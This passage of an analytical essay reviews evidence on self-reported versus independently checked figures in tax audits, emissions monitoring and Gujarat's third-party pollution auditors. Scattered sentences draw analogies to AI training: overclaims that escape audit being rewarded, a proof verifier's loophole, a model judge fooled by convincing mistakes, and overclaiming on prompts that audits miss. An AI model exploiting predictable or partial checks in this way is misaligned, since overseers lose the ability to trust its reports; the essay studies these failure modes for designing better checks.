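The 37% figure exaggerates the contrast. Self-reported gains partly cancel with self-reported deductions and losses, so the net income in the denominator is small. When a taxpayer overstated a deduction, the researchers also counted the whole error as self-reported, even if a third party had reported part of it. The 16% rate for positive income avoids both problems and is still more than 60 times the corresponding rate for third-party reported income. All these rates are minimums because they include only what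 inspectors found, and inspectors are more likely to miss income that leaves no record.

### Is it the information or the people?

SKAT didn't decide at random which income third parties would report. People with cash earnings might be less honest than people with wages, or self-employment might attract those who want to evade tax. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because independent contractors understated payments by only 0.9% when the companies they worked for reported those payments to SKAT.

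Employers also withhold tax from wages, which could itself deter evasion. But the evasion rate was only 2.1% on third-party-reported income with no tax withheld, compared with 0.2% on income with both reporting and withholding. Reporting therefore seems to account for most of the deterrent effect.

To test the role of social factors, Kleven and colleagues tried to predict which returns the auditors would correct. The presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's automatic warning flags, explained 17.1% of the variation. Sex, age, marriage, church membership, home ownership, place of residence and type of employer explained 2.1%. Adding these to the first set raised the total only to 17.4%.

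Social norms could still play a large role, because a norm that nearly all Danes share would not show up as a difference between them. The data contain a hint of such a norm. Before deductions, people declared about 86% of the self-reported income that auditors could establish. American officials once multiplied the evasion their audits uncovered by 3.28 to allow for what auditors missed. Kleven and colleagues consider that factor very imprecise, but even if it applied here, people would have declared about two thirds of this income. A risk-neutral taxpayer facing a low and constant chance of detection would have declared none of it. Some people may have been honest on principle, and others may have thought a suspiciously low figure would attract an audit.

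### The effect of a past audit

Audits also changed what people reported the next year. The audited group's net income rose by 2,554 kroner more than the unaudited group's, or 45% of the understatement the audits had found in this sample. Its tax rose by 1,377 kroner more, or 55% of the extra tax the audits had established. About 91% of the effect on income came from self-reported income. The effect on third-party reported income was small and could have been due to chance.

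Kleven and colleagues explain this as learning. An audit makes people think detection is more likely, but they already expect detection on income reported by third parties. Some people may also have learned that a deduction wasn't allowed and stopped claiming it, which would raise their reported income without changing their willingness to cheat.

An audit that finds nothing could have the opposite effect, because a taxpayer who sees an inspector miss hidden income learns that hiding it is safer than it seemed. The Danish experiment gives little evidence on this. Inspectors contacted people only when they suspected an error, so most people whose audits found nothing never knew about them. The average effect therefore comes mainly from audits that at least raised questions. In self-rewarding training, an audit that missed an overclaim would do direct damage, because the overclaim would keep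 its reward and the update would reinforce it.

Earlier American studies had found no significant effect of audits on later returns, but their designs made an effect hard to detect. Some used a programme in which officials told taxpayers they had been chosen at random for a special study, which gave them little reason to expect another audit. Others used ordinary audits, which officials aim at suspicious returns, so the audited and unaudited taxpayers already differed.

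### The effect of a threatened audit

Among employees who received no letter, 13.4% changed the net income on their pre-filled return. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all the additional changes increased taxable income. The effect was larger among people SKAT had not audited the year before, which fits the idea that those it had audited already expected scrutiny.

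The letter saying that an audit was certain had about twice the effect of the letter giving a 50% chance of one. In the simplest model, a risk-neutral taxpayer who expects no fine should ignore a 50% chance, because underreporting would still succeed half the time. Those who responded to it may have disliked risk, expected a fine, or rechecked their return. Among people who had not been audited the year before, the letters also seemed to prompt a few more changes that reduced taxable income, as rechecking would.

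The experiment measured how many people changed their returns, but the amounts varied too much to estimate reliably. It also covered only employees, who have little self-reported income to hide. The stated probabilities were for being audited, and the chance that an inspector would find hidden income was lower.

### High earners in Minnesota

*The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), an earlier study, suggests that the threat of an audit might sometimes backfire. In January 1995, the state's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that officials would examine their next state and federal returns, and might review earlier years if they found irregularities. The researchers compared changes in these taxpayers' reported income and tax with those of a control group that received no letter.

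People with low and middle incomes, who made up 97% of taxpayers, reported more income and paid more tax. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Christian, Slemrod and Blumenthal, 2001) found a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade. The effect was not statistically significant among people who had no business or farm income and paid no estimated tax. This pattern matches the later Danish results.

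Accounts differ on how taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 responded. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod wrote in an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), that these taxpayers' reported income "fell sharply relative to the control group". Coleman describes a mixed reaction with little net effect on taxes, and Kleven and colleagues note that the fall was not statistically significant. The department had chosen a sample size that could detect a 5% change across the whole group, so the results for one income bracket are much less certain, and the fall may have been due to chance.

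The explanation Blumenthal and colleagues propose is still useful because it identifies a way audits can fail. They treat an audit as a negotiation. Suppose an inspector thinks a taxpayer earned $300,000, and the two usually settle halfway between that figure and the one on the return. A return showing $250,000 leads to a settlement of $275,000, and a return showing $200,000 leads to one of $250,000, so a taxpayer who expects an audit does better to start low. The break-even formula assumes that an audit establishes the true score whatever the report claims. If the report can influence the result, more audits don't necessarily make reports more honest. A model judge that accepts convincing mistakes has a similar weakness.

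The Minnesota researchers also tested appeals to conscience by sending each of two letters to about 20,000 people. One explained what taxes pay for. The other told people that most taxpayers are honest, contrary to what many Minnesotans believed. Coleman reports a modest rise in reported income and tax from the second letter only. According to Kleven and colleagues, a later analysis by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found no effect from such appeals.

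### Misreporting on the unchecked lines

Third-party reports usually cover only part of a return. Most Danish employees have few other lines they could use to offset the reported income, but a company can declare more revenue and then claim higher costs. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to check company revenue systematically in 2011.

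The authority could estimate a company's sales from its customers' records. A business that wanted to deduct a purchase from its value-added tax had to name the supplier and the amount, so buyers had a reason to report sales that the seller might prefer to hide. The authority also had data on credit cards, exports and bank interest. Between 2008 and 2010, 24% of company returns declared less revenue than these sources showed, and the true share was probably higher because the sources were incomplete.

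In 2011 and 2012, the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking companies to correct returns they had already filed. Only 10% to 20% filed a correction. Some notices never reached the right person, but most companies failed to respond. Legal limits made it hard to prosecute them, and detecting false reports does little to deter companies from filing them if there are no consequences.

When a notice gave the tax authority's figure for a company's revenue, 36% of the companies that filed a correction declared exactly that amount. Companies that changed their reported revenue raised it by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. When the notice mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size, they raised it by only 36 cents, which suggests that many were still underreporting after the correction.

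The companies also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. Suppose a company declared $190,500 in revenue and the authority found $255,300. With the average response, the company would add about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only $2,400. Ecuadorian companies paid 25% tax on profit after giving 15% of it to employees. The correction would bring in about $510 in tax, compared with $12,800 if declared costs had stayed the same.

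Some of the added costs may have been real, but honest correction is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a company hiding revenue may also leave out real costs, because a small business with a normal profit margin attracts less attention than a large one with a thin margin. However, costs rose by a similar proportion whether the discrepancy was large or small. The profit margin on the added amounts was also unrelated to the margin a company had first declared, whereas the two should have been related if the company had merely forgotten some transactions. Companies most often put the added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which officials could hardly verify without a full audit.

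The notices went out after the business in question had finished, so companies changed only what they reported. The checks made one line of the return more accurate but left the total tax almost unchanged. DeepSeek's proof verifier had a similar loophole while its reward checked only its scores and not the faults it listed. A check on one part of a report succeeds only if the final result improves, and agreement on the checked part can't establish that.

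### The US tax gap

The United States publishes regular estimates of its tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The latest figures, from October 2024, put the gap at $696 billion for the 2022 tax year, or about 15% of the tax owed. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* divides this into $539 billion from understated returns, $94 billion that people declared but didn't pay on time, and $63 billion from people who didn't file on time.

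US taxpayers reported wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. Employers also report this income and withhold tax from it. Taxpayers misreported about 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the earnings of sole proprietors and farmers. That income accounted for $179 billion of the $381 billion in income tax that individuals failed to pay by understating their income, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The $606 billion in the title is the gap that remains after late payments and enforcement.

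The 55% is not directly comparable with the Danish rates, partly because it includes an estimate of what auditors missed. It also relies on misreporting rates estimated from individual returns for 2014 to 2016. The Internal Revenue Service's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the agency applied those rates to the income that people reported for 2022. This method assumes that people's honesty had not changed since those audits, so the figures can't show whether it had.

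The next update was due in autumn 2025 but was still delayed when Johnson, formerly the agency's chief data and analytics officer, wrote about it in 2026. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, had questioned how useful the estimates were and begun reviewing the method. Johnson argues that the delay will make it harder to judge how recent changes in tax law and staffing have affected compliance. The agency needs new audits of randomly chosen returns to detect a change in honesty, because it can't tell from taxpayers' own reports how accurate they are.

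### Weak evidence on fines

The Danish and Minnesota experiments varied the chance of an audit, and the notices in Ecuador informed companies of detected discrepancies. None of them varied the size of the fine, so they can't test Becker's idea that rare but severe punishment could replace frequent checks. Statistical studies of ordinary tax records can't easily test it either, because tax authorities rarely publish details of their enforcement and taxpayers conceal their evasion. Governments may also get tougher because evasion has increased, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

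Laboratory experiments do vary fines. Participants, mostly students, receive income over several rounds, decide how much to declare, and sometimes face an audit. Higher fines make them declare more, but in experiments that Kleven and colleagues review, realistic fines and audit rates had only a small effect. Participants in these experiments also cheated more than real taxpayers do. Kleven and colleagues knew of no such experiment that included third-party reports, which best explain the Danish results.

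Honest mistakes also limit how large a fine can reasonably be. The Danish auditors found that people had overstated their taxable income by an average of 511 kroner, presumably by accident, and understated it by 4,255. If accidents are equally large in both directions, about 12% of the understatement was accidental. A fine of 23 times the evaded tax would punish people who made honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate cheats, unless officials could tell them apart. Matching avoids much of this problem because a computer can correct wrong figures on any return without anyone deciding whether the taxpayer meant to cheat.

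## Self-reported emissions compared with independent measurements

Officials start from emissions figures that factories supply, and how a factory gets its figure depends on the pollutant. A power plant can calculate its carbon dioxide from the fuel it burns. Coal that is 60% carbon gives off 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and the supplier's invoices independently record how much coal the plant bought. Sulphur dioxide emissions also depend on how well the plant cleans its exhaust, so plants measure them in the chimney, either by taking occasional samples or by running a meter continuously. Methane escapes mostly through leaks and faulty equipment, so invoices don't record it. Oil and gas companies have usually estimated it by counting their valves, tanks and compressors and multiplying each count by an emission factor, the average leak rate for that type of equipment.

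A plant's reported emissions can be too low because someone falsified them or because the reporting method underestimates them. Inspections and penalties can deter falsification, but they don't help when a plant correctly follows a flawed method. An independent measurement shows how large the gap is between the reported and measured emissions, and how the gap varies can help explain it. A badly calibrated meter should be about as wrong whether the plant is close to its limit or far below it. If the gap appears only when a low figure benefits the plant, it is more likely that the plant is causing it deliberately.

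### One form, filled in by firms or by inspectors

Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, describes an experiment on hazardous substances in products, in which Norway's environmental agency compared what firms admitted with what inspectors found. The agency had a list of about 2,000 firms that imported manufactured goods from Asia, such as toys, electronics and building products. Up to 2010 it carried out 534 audits, choosing at random which firms would receive a visit and which would audit themselves. Both kinds of audit used the same form of about eight pages, which asked about the substances in the firm's products, its handling of waste and its knowledge of the rules. Officials filled in the form during visits, while self-auditing firms completed it themselves and posted it back. The agency's staff then judged from each form whether the firm had broken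 the rules.

They found at least one violation in 54% of the 114 visits and 30% of the 420 self-audits. Since chance decided who got a visit, the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups. Self-audits therefore missed roughly 44% of the firms that a visit would have caught. (Telle's text says that self-audits detected violations in 80% fewer firms, but 80% is how much more often the visits detected them.)

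Telle interprets the gap as evasion, but acknowledges that ignorance could explain part of it and that some of this ignorance may be self-imposed. A firm may not know, for example, that its toys contain a restricted substance. The agency usually answered a first violation with a warning and a deadline, and punished only firms that failed to cooperate. A warning amounts to a penalty F of about zero, so a firm could put off learning the rules until someone caught it.

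The warnings may also explain why announcing more audits had no clear effect. The agency wrote to randomly chosen firms that audits would become more frequent, and later found violations in 41% of these firms and 33% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Being audited had more effect. Of the firms audited the year before, 26% had a violation, compared with 41% of the rest. The reduction was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. However, about four fifths of audits were self-audits, so part of the improvement may have come from firms learning which answers cause trouble.

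### Chinese power plants under a stricter limit

A change in Chinese regulations, unlike Telle's experiment, varied how much firms stood to gain from a false report. On 1 July 2014, the limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants fell from 400 to 50 milligrams per cubic metre in the most polluted and populous regions, and to 200 elsewhere. Many plants already had meters that uploaded hourly readings to a public website.

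Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with NASA satellite measurements of the air around the plants. They had meter data from 256 plants in four provinces, but the satellite can't separate the emissions of plants that are close together, as most are. They therefore limited the comparison to 35 plants that each made up at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. The table shows how the two measurements changed after the deadline, adjusted for season and for differences between plants and years. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic units.

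| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in meter readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate limit | 200 | -28% | -19% |
| Strict limit | 50 | -40% | No measurable change |

The satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so its readings should fall by less than the meters' readings. In the regions with the moderate limit, both sets of readings fell by almost the same amount once the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the nearby capacity. Under the strict limit, the meters showed a larger drop, but the satellite showed none.

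A constant error in the meters can't explain this difference. A meter that always reads 20% low shows the same percentage change as an accurate one, so the error would have had to grow after July 2014, and mainly where the limit was strictest. Karplus and colleagues suggest that plants may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. They may also have shifted production to boilers without meters, in which case every reading could be accurate but the plant's total wrong. The researchers found no rise in sulphur dioxide from other nearby factories that could have hidden a real improvement.

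The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The strict regions supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, so the comparison there probably depends on about seven plants. The 95% range for the fall in their meter readings runs from about 4% to 62%. After the deadline, only about half of the hourly readings in the strict regions met the new limit, so many plants were still reporting violations rather than simply reporting whatever the limit required.

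China had historically punished false data less heavily than emissions above the limit, which gave plants a motive to falsify. A plant that expected only the smaller penalty would save money by falsifying its readings even if it knew that inspectors would catch it, so more frequent inspections can't correct the incentive.

There are similar doubts about Chinese air pollution data. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) found significant differences between readings from monitors run by local governments and those from monitors at US embassies and consulates. Readings from different parts of a city can differ without any misreporting, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that follows the same plants through a change in the rules.

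### Monitors that run every sixth day

An accurate instrument can still give a misleading average if people know when it will run. US counties must keep particles in the air below national limits, and those that fail face tighter rules for factories and can have federal highway funding blocked. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many monitors run only one day in six and published the dates before the year began. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare pollution on those days with pollution on the other five.

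Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution measured by satellite was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that took readings every sixth day. Weather, weekly traffic and satellite faults wouldn't follow a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Zou found no such gap around sites that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared after the closure, mainly because the air got dirtier on the days that had been monitored. People had apparently been cutting pollution on those days without making up for it on the others.

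The average gap was small, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's fine-particle pollution was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit. If a 7% gap lasted all year at ground level, the monitored days would understate the true average by about 5.5%. A county with a true average of 15.5 would then record about 14.6 and appear to meet the limit.

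Factories would find it hard to coordinate such cuts by themselves and seldom see the latest monitoring results, but local governments do see them. Those governments were about 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days than on other days. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so warnings can't have caused most of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many jobs in wood-product manufacturing, where factories typically used only about 60% of their capacity and could more easily change when they worked.

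If monitoring dates are published, a city can lower its recorded average without falsifying any readings by cutting pollution on about 61 days a year. If it couldn't predict the dates, the same 61 days of cuts would lower the recorded average by only about a sixth as much. To get the full effect, it would have to cut pollution on all 365 days, which would make the air cleaner year-round.

The break-even formula shows the same difference. An unpredictable audit rate of one in six makes cheating unprofitable on every day if the penalty F is greater than 5. When everyone knows the dates, the rate is 1 on one day and 0 on the other five, and no penalty has any effect on those five. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness with software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests. A model in training could do something similar without planning to. If audits covered only one recognisable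 kind of prompt, training would discourage overclaiming on those prompts and reinforce it on all others.

Random dates are the obvious remedy, but Zou notes that they would be hard to manage because staff have to visit the sites to collect filters. A random calendar drawn up in advance might also leak to local governments that have a reason to use it. More frequent monitoring could help. Sites that ran every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could be due to chance. However, the EPA often used the more frequent schedules in more polluted places, so the same change might not work everywhere. The main obstacle is cost. According to 1993 EPA figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year to run every sixth day and $41,000 to run daily.

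Operators can also bias an average by leaving days out. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors collected fewer samples when local governments had issued pollution alerts. A monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on alert days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. Ordinary breakdowns would also reduce the number of samples, but they are less likely to coincide with alerts. A regulator can remove much of the benefit of skipping a day by estimating that day's pollution from other data, such as satellite measurements.

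### Methane leaks that calculations miss

Reported methane emissions can differ greatly from measured emissions even when companies follow the official method correctly. In 2018, Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the US oil and gas industry released about 60% more methane than the EPA's inventory showed. They based this estimate on measurements at facilities and checked it against aircraft observations. In 2024, Sherwin and colleagues combined nearly a million aerial measurements of sites in six producing regions. Emissions there averaged about 3% of gas production, roughly three times the rate in the national inventory, and ranged from 0.75% to 9.6% between regions. Six regions may not represent the whole country, so the size of the national gap is less certain.

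Much of the problem is that a few sites leak far more than the rest. In most of the aerial surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of all well-site emissions. Suppose a company has 1,000 sites, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram an hour and ten leak 200, for a total of 2,990 kilograms an hour. If engineers set the emission factor by measuring 50 sites at random, they have about a 60% chance of missing all ten large leaks. If they do miss them, the factor would be 1 kilogram an hour per site, and the company would report about a third of its true emissions. An auditor who checked the company's site count and arithmetic would find nothing wrong. Correcting the figure requires a better factor or direct measurement of the sites.

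Self-interest can still affect the choice of method. The EPA revised its methane reporting rules in 2024 to cover emissions that earlier reports had left out. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how oil and gas companies then pressed the agency to weaken the revision. An energy analyst had told a trade group in 2023 that the new rule would be a "major PR headache". One consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise by four to ten times, and another expected an increase of roughly 16%. Either increase could occur without any change in actual emissions.

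A company that uses the required method isn't misreporting, even if the method gives a low figure. But the company is partly to blame for the error if it has lobbied to keep the method. If the 16% estimate is about right, even the revised reports would show emissions well below the aerial survey estimates.

### Reporting rules in 2026

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which supplies much of the company data for such comparisons, may largely end. It covers about 8,200 large emitters, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, and began collecting data in 2010. An industrial site generally has to report if its yearly greenhouse gas emissions are equivalent to at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA checks the reports itself and doesn't require companies to hire an outside verifier.

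In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories in its greenhouse gas reporting programme. Congress had made reporting compulsory for the remaining category, oil and gas, so the agency proposed to drop gas distribution from it and suspend the other reports until 2034, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*. In February 2026, it moved the deadline for the 2025 figures from 31 March to 30 October, when it expected to have finished the repeal. The repeal was still pending in mid-August. Meanwhile, some states have been expanding their own programmes, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

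Companies also have less to gain from reporting low emissions. In March 2025, Congress struck down the rule under which oil and gas companies would have paid for excess methane emissions. EPA (2026) announced in September that it had repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Scripps News' *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026) reported in October that the administration was preparing to relax the methane rule for drilling too. These changes give companies less reason to falsify their figures, but honest errors in the method remain. Without company reports, aerial surveys could still find large leaks, but researchers would have fewer figures to compare with the survey results.

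The European Union relies on outside verification. Under its Emissions Trading System, a plant must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so underreporting saves it money. Each year an accredited verifier checks the data in the plant's emissions report, normally visits the site, and must approve the report. The EU's 2024 methane regulation also calls for independent verification, and for oil and gas companies to move from general emission factors towards measurements at their own sites. A verifier can catch false entries and mistakes in applying the method, but under the trading system the plant chooses and pays the verifier.

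## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the checker

An auditor who depends on a plant for work has a reason to give that plant a good report. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996, and for years the plants hired and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, that changed what auditors stood to gain from their reports. At the same time, the four economists ran another experiment that doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants.

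### How the old system rewarded leniency

The audits began after farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a nonprofit that helped fund the research. The lawsuit led the Gujarat High Court to order outside audits in addition to the board's own inspections. An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board once a year.

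The safeguards were strict on paper. The board could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that didn't submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have done all the measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry representatives asked the court to abolish the audits because the board didn't follow them up.

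The auditors' readings were also suspicious. The limit for suspended particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment, 73% of readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were above it. Honest auditors could have found this pattern if plants had cleaned their exhaust just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met.

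Independent measurements at the same plants ruled out both explanations. Only 19% of those readings were just below the limit, and 59% were above it. They also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had made clean plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

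### The reform

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, while 240 stayed in the old one.

Under the new system, a plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. Whatever the report showed, the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the 20% rate, but the repeat visits were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit.

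In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the colleges' readings varied. They averaged the results for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then took the midpoint:

accuracy index = (average water difference + average air difference)/2.

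An auditor whose readings were 0.6 standard deviations too low for water and 0.2 too low for air would have an index of -0.4. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

The index averages differences in both directions, so chance variation in a plant's emissions over ten days tends to cancel out, while a habit of understating pollution does not. An auditor could exploit this by overstating one pollutant to offset understating another. The scheme also ranked auditors against each other, much as GRPO compares answers within a group, so half of them would have earned the top rate even if all of them had understated pollution.

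### More accurate reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers 1,118 pairs of readings across the two systems. The table compares them, with the compliance figures for the new system calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
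| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, from auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, from repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, from auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, from repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Auditors' average reading minus the repeat measurement (standard deviations) | -0.30 | -0.09 |

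The excess of compliant readings in the auditors' reports fell from about 29 percentage points to 5. Auditors' readings rose by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the repeat measurements, which removed about 70% of the average understatement. Some false reporting remained, since auditors in the new system still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

The result is unlikely to be due to more honest auditors volunteering for the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Across both years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. When the researchers compared the same firms' readings with the repeat measurements, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, but this estimate rests on fewer readings and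 could be due to chance.

The colleges chose old-system plants for repeat measurements partly at random, but they gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the new system. The 29-point figure may therefore not represent every auditor in the old system. In a typical year, about 30% of plants in the experiment filed no audit report, although the rates were similar in both groups.

### Cleaner plants

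Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution directly at 408 plants, whether or not the plants had filed reports. Among plants outside the inspection experiment, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was only 0.05 and could be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network involved in the experiment, puts the combined reduction in air and water pollutants at 28%.

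Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. The worst polluters therefore risked the most from an accurate report. The tax notices in Ecuador carried little such threat.

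The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were real, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, based mostly on assumptions about the harm from pollution.

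### Which change mattered?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some rechecking. Without rechecking, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still have a reason to invent readings.

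Higher pay alone probably didn't make honesty worthwhile. The average fee was 21,000 rupees higher than in the old system, but the researchers estimate that an auditor who had previously taken no measurements had to spend about 26,000 more to do them. The threat of losing future work may also have mattered, because the board could already bar dishonest auditors and repeat measurements gave it a better chance of identifying them.

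Pay for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Auditors' readings in the new system had been falling, probably because plants were getting cleaner. When the new pay scheme started, the readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to this trend and to the old system. Such a jump is hard to explain unless auditors began reporting more of the pollution they found.

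But the researchers didn't randomize when pay changed, and other things changed too. They had scored each auditor's first-year readings to show how the accuracy index worked, and they reassigned auditors to plants at the start of the year. The feedback from those scores or a different mix of auditors could account for part of the jump.

The repeat measurements may themselves have improved reporting. During the last round, audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, where they hadn't expected rechecks, but not at plants in the new system, where they already expected them. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative. The Danish tax audits likewise had most of their effect where people had not expected checks.

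The rechecks also depended on the independence of the colleges, which were licensed to audit only a different class of plants and so couldn't compete for the auditors' clients. DeepSeek's meta-verifier similarly checks the proof verifier. Any such arrangement moves some of the trust to the last checker, and Duflo and colleagues warn that colleges and auditors might begin to collude over a longer period.

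### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission to change a system the court had created. The new rules took effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, and neither auditors nor officials have a say in the assignments. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed.

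The board did not keep the repeat measurements when the experiment became policy. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were examining the audit reports themselves instead of paying academic auditors to recheck readings at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and put off the rest. 3ie mentions limited money and staff, and the influence of existing auditors, as possible reasons.

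Gujarat therefore adopted a combination that the experiment did not test. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but an auditor who invents readings is less likely to get caught. The 80% drop in false compliance doesn't show how accurate audits are under these rules, and neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports new measurements of accuracy.

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. In 2019 they still relied on companies to certify their own compliance. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform. The US EPA cited the Gujarat experiment in guidance on independent verification.

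In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require random assignment of auditors to projects, but they also list audits assigned by the "project proponent", the party being audited, among an auditor's duties. If companies can use the audits they assign to prove compliance, the old conflict of interest could return. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also assign an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeat measurements.

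### Twice as many inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested a more familiar remedy, more frequent inspections, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants and required the extra visits to be assigned at random among them. Compliance rose only slightly.

The main reason appears to be that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits to plants the regulator had chosen. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so most of the extra visits probably posed little threat to the plants.

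The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen, so Duflo and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate the two effects. In the model, the regulator has a rough indication of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They estimate that half of the plants received less than one targeted inspection a year, while those that seemed dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

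That ratio depends on the model, because the experiment didn't directly compare equal numbers of targeted and random visits. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution, so its choices could have been better still. More accurate audits could help improve that information.

### More checks or better incentives?

If an audit establishes the truth only with probability q, the break-even condition for honesty becomes

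pq > 1/(1 + F).

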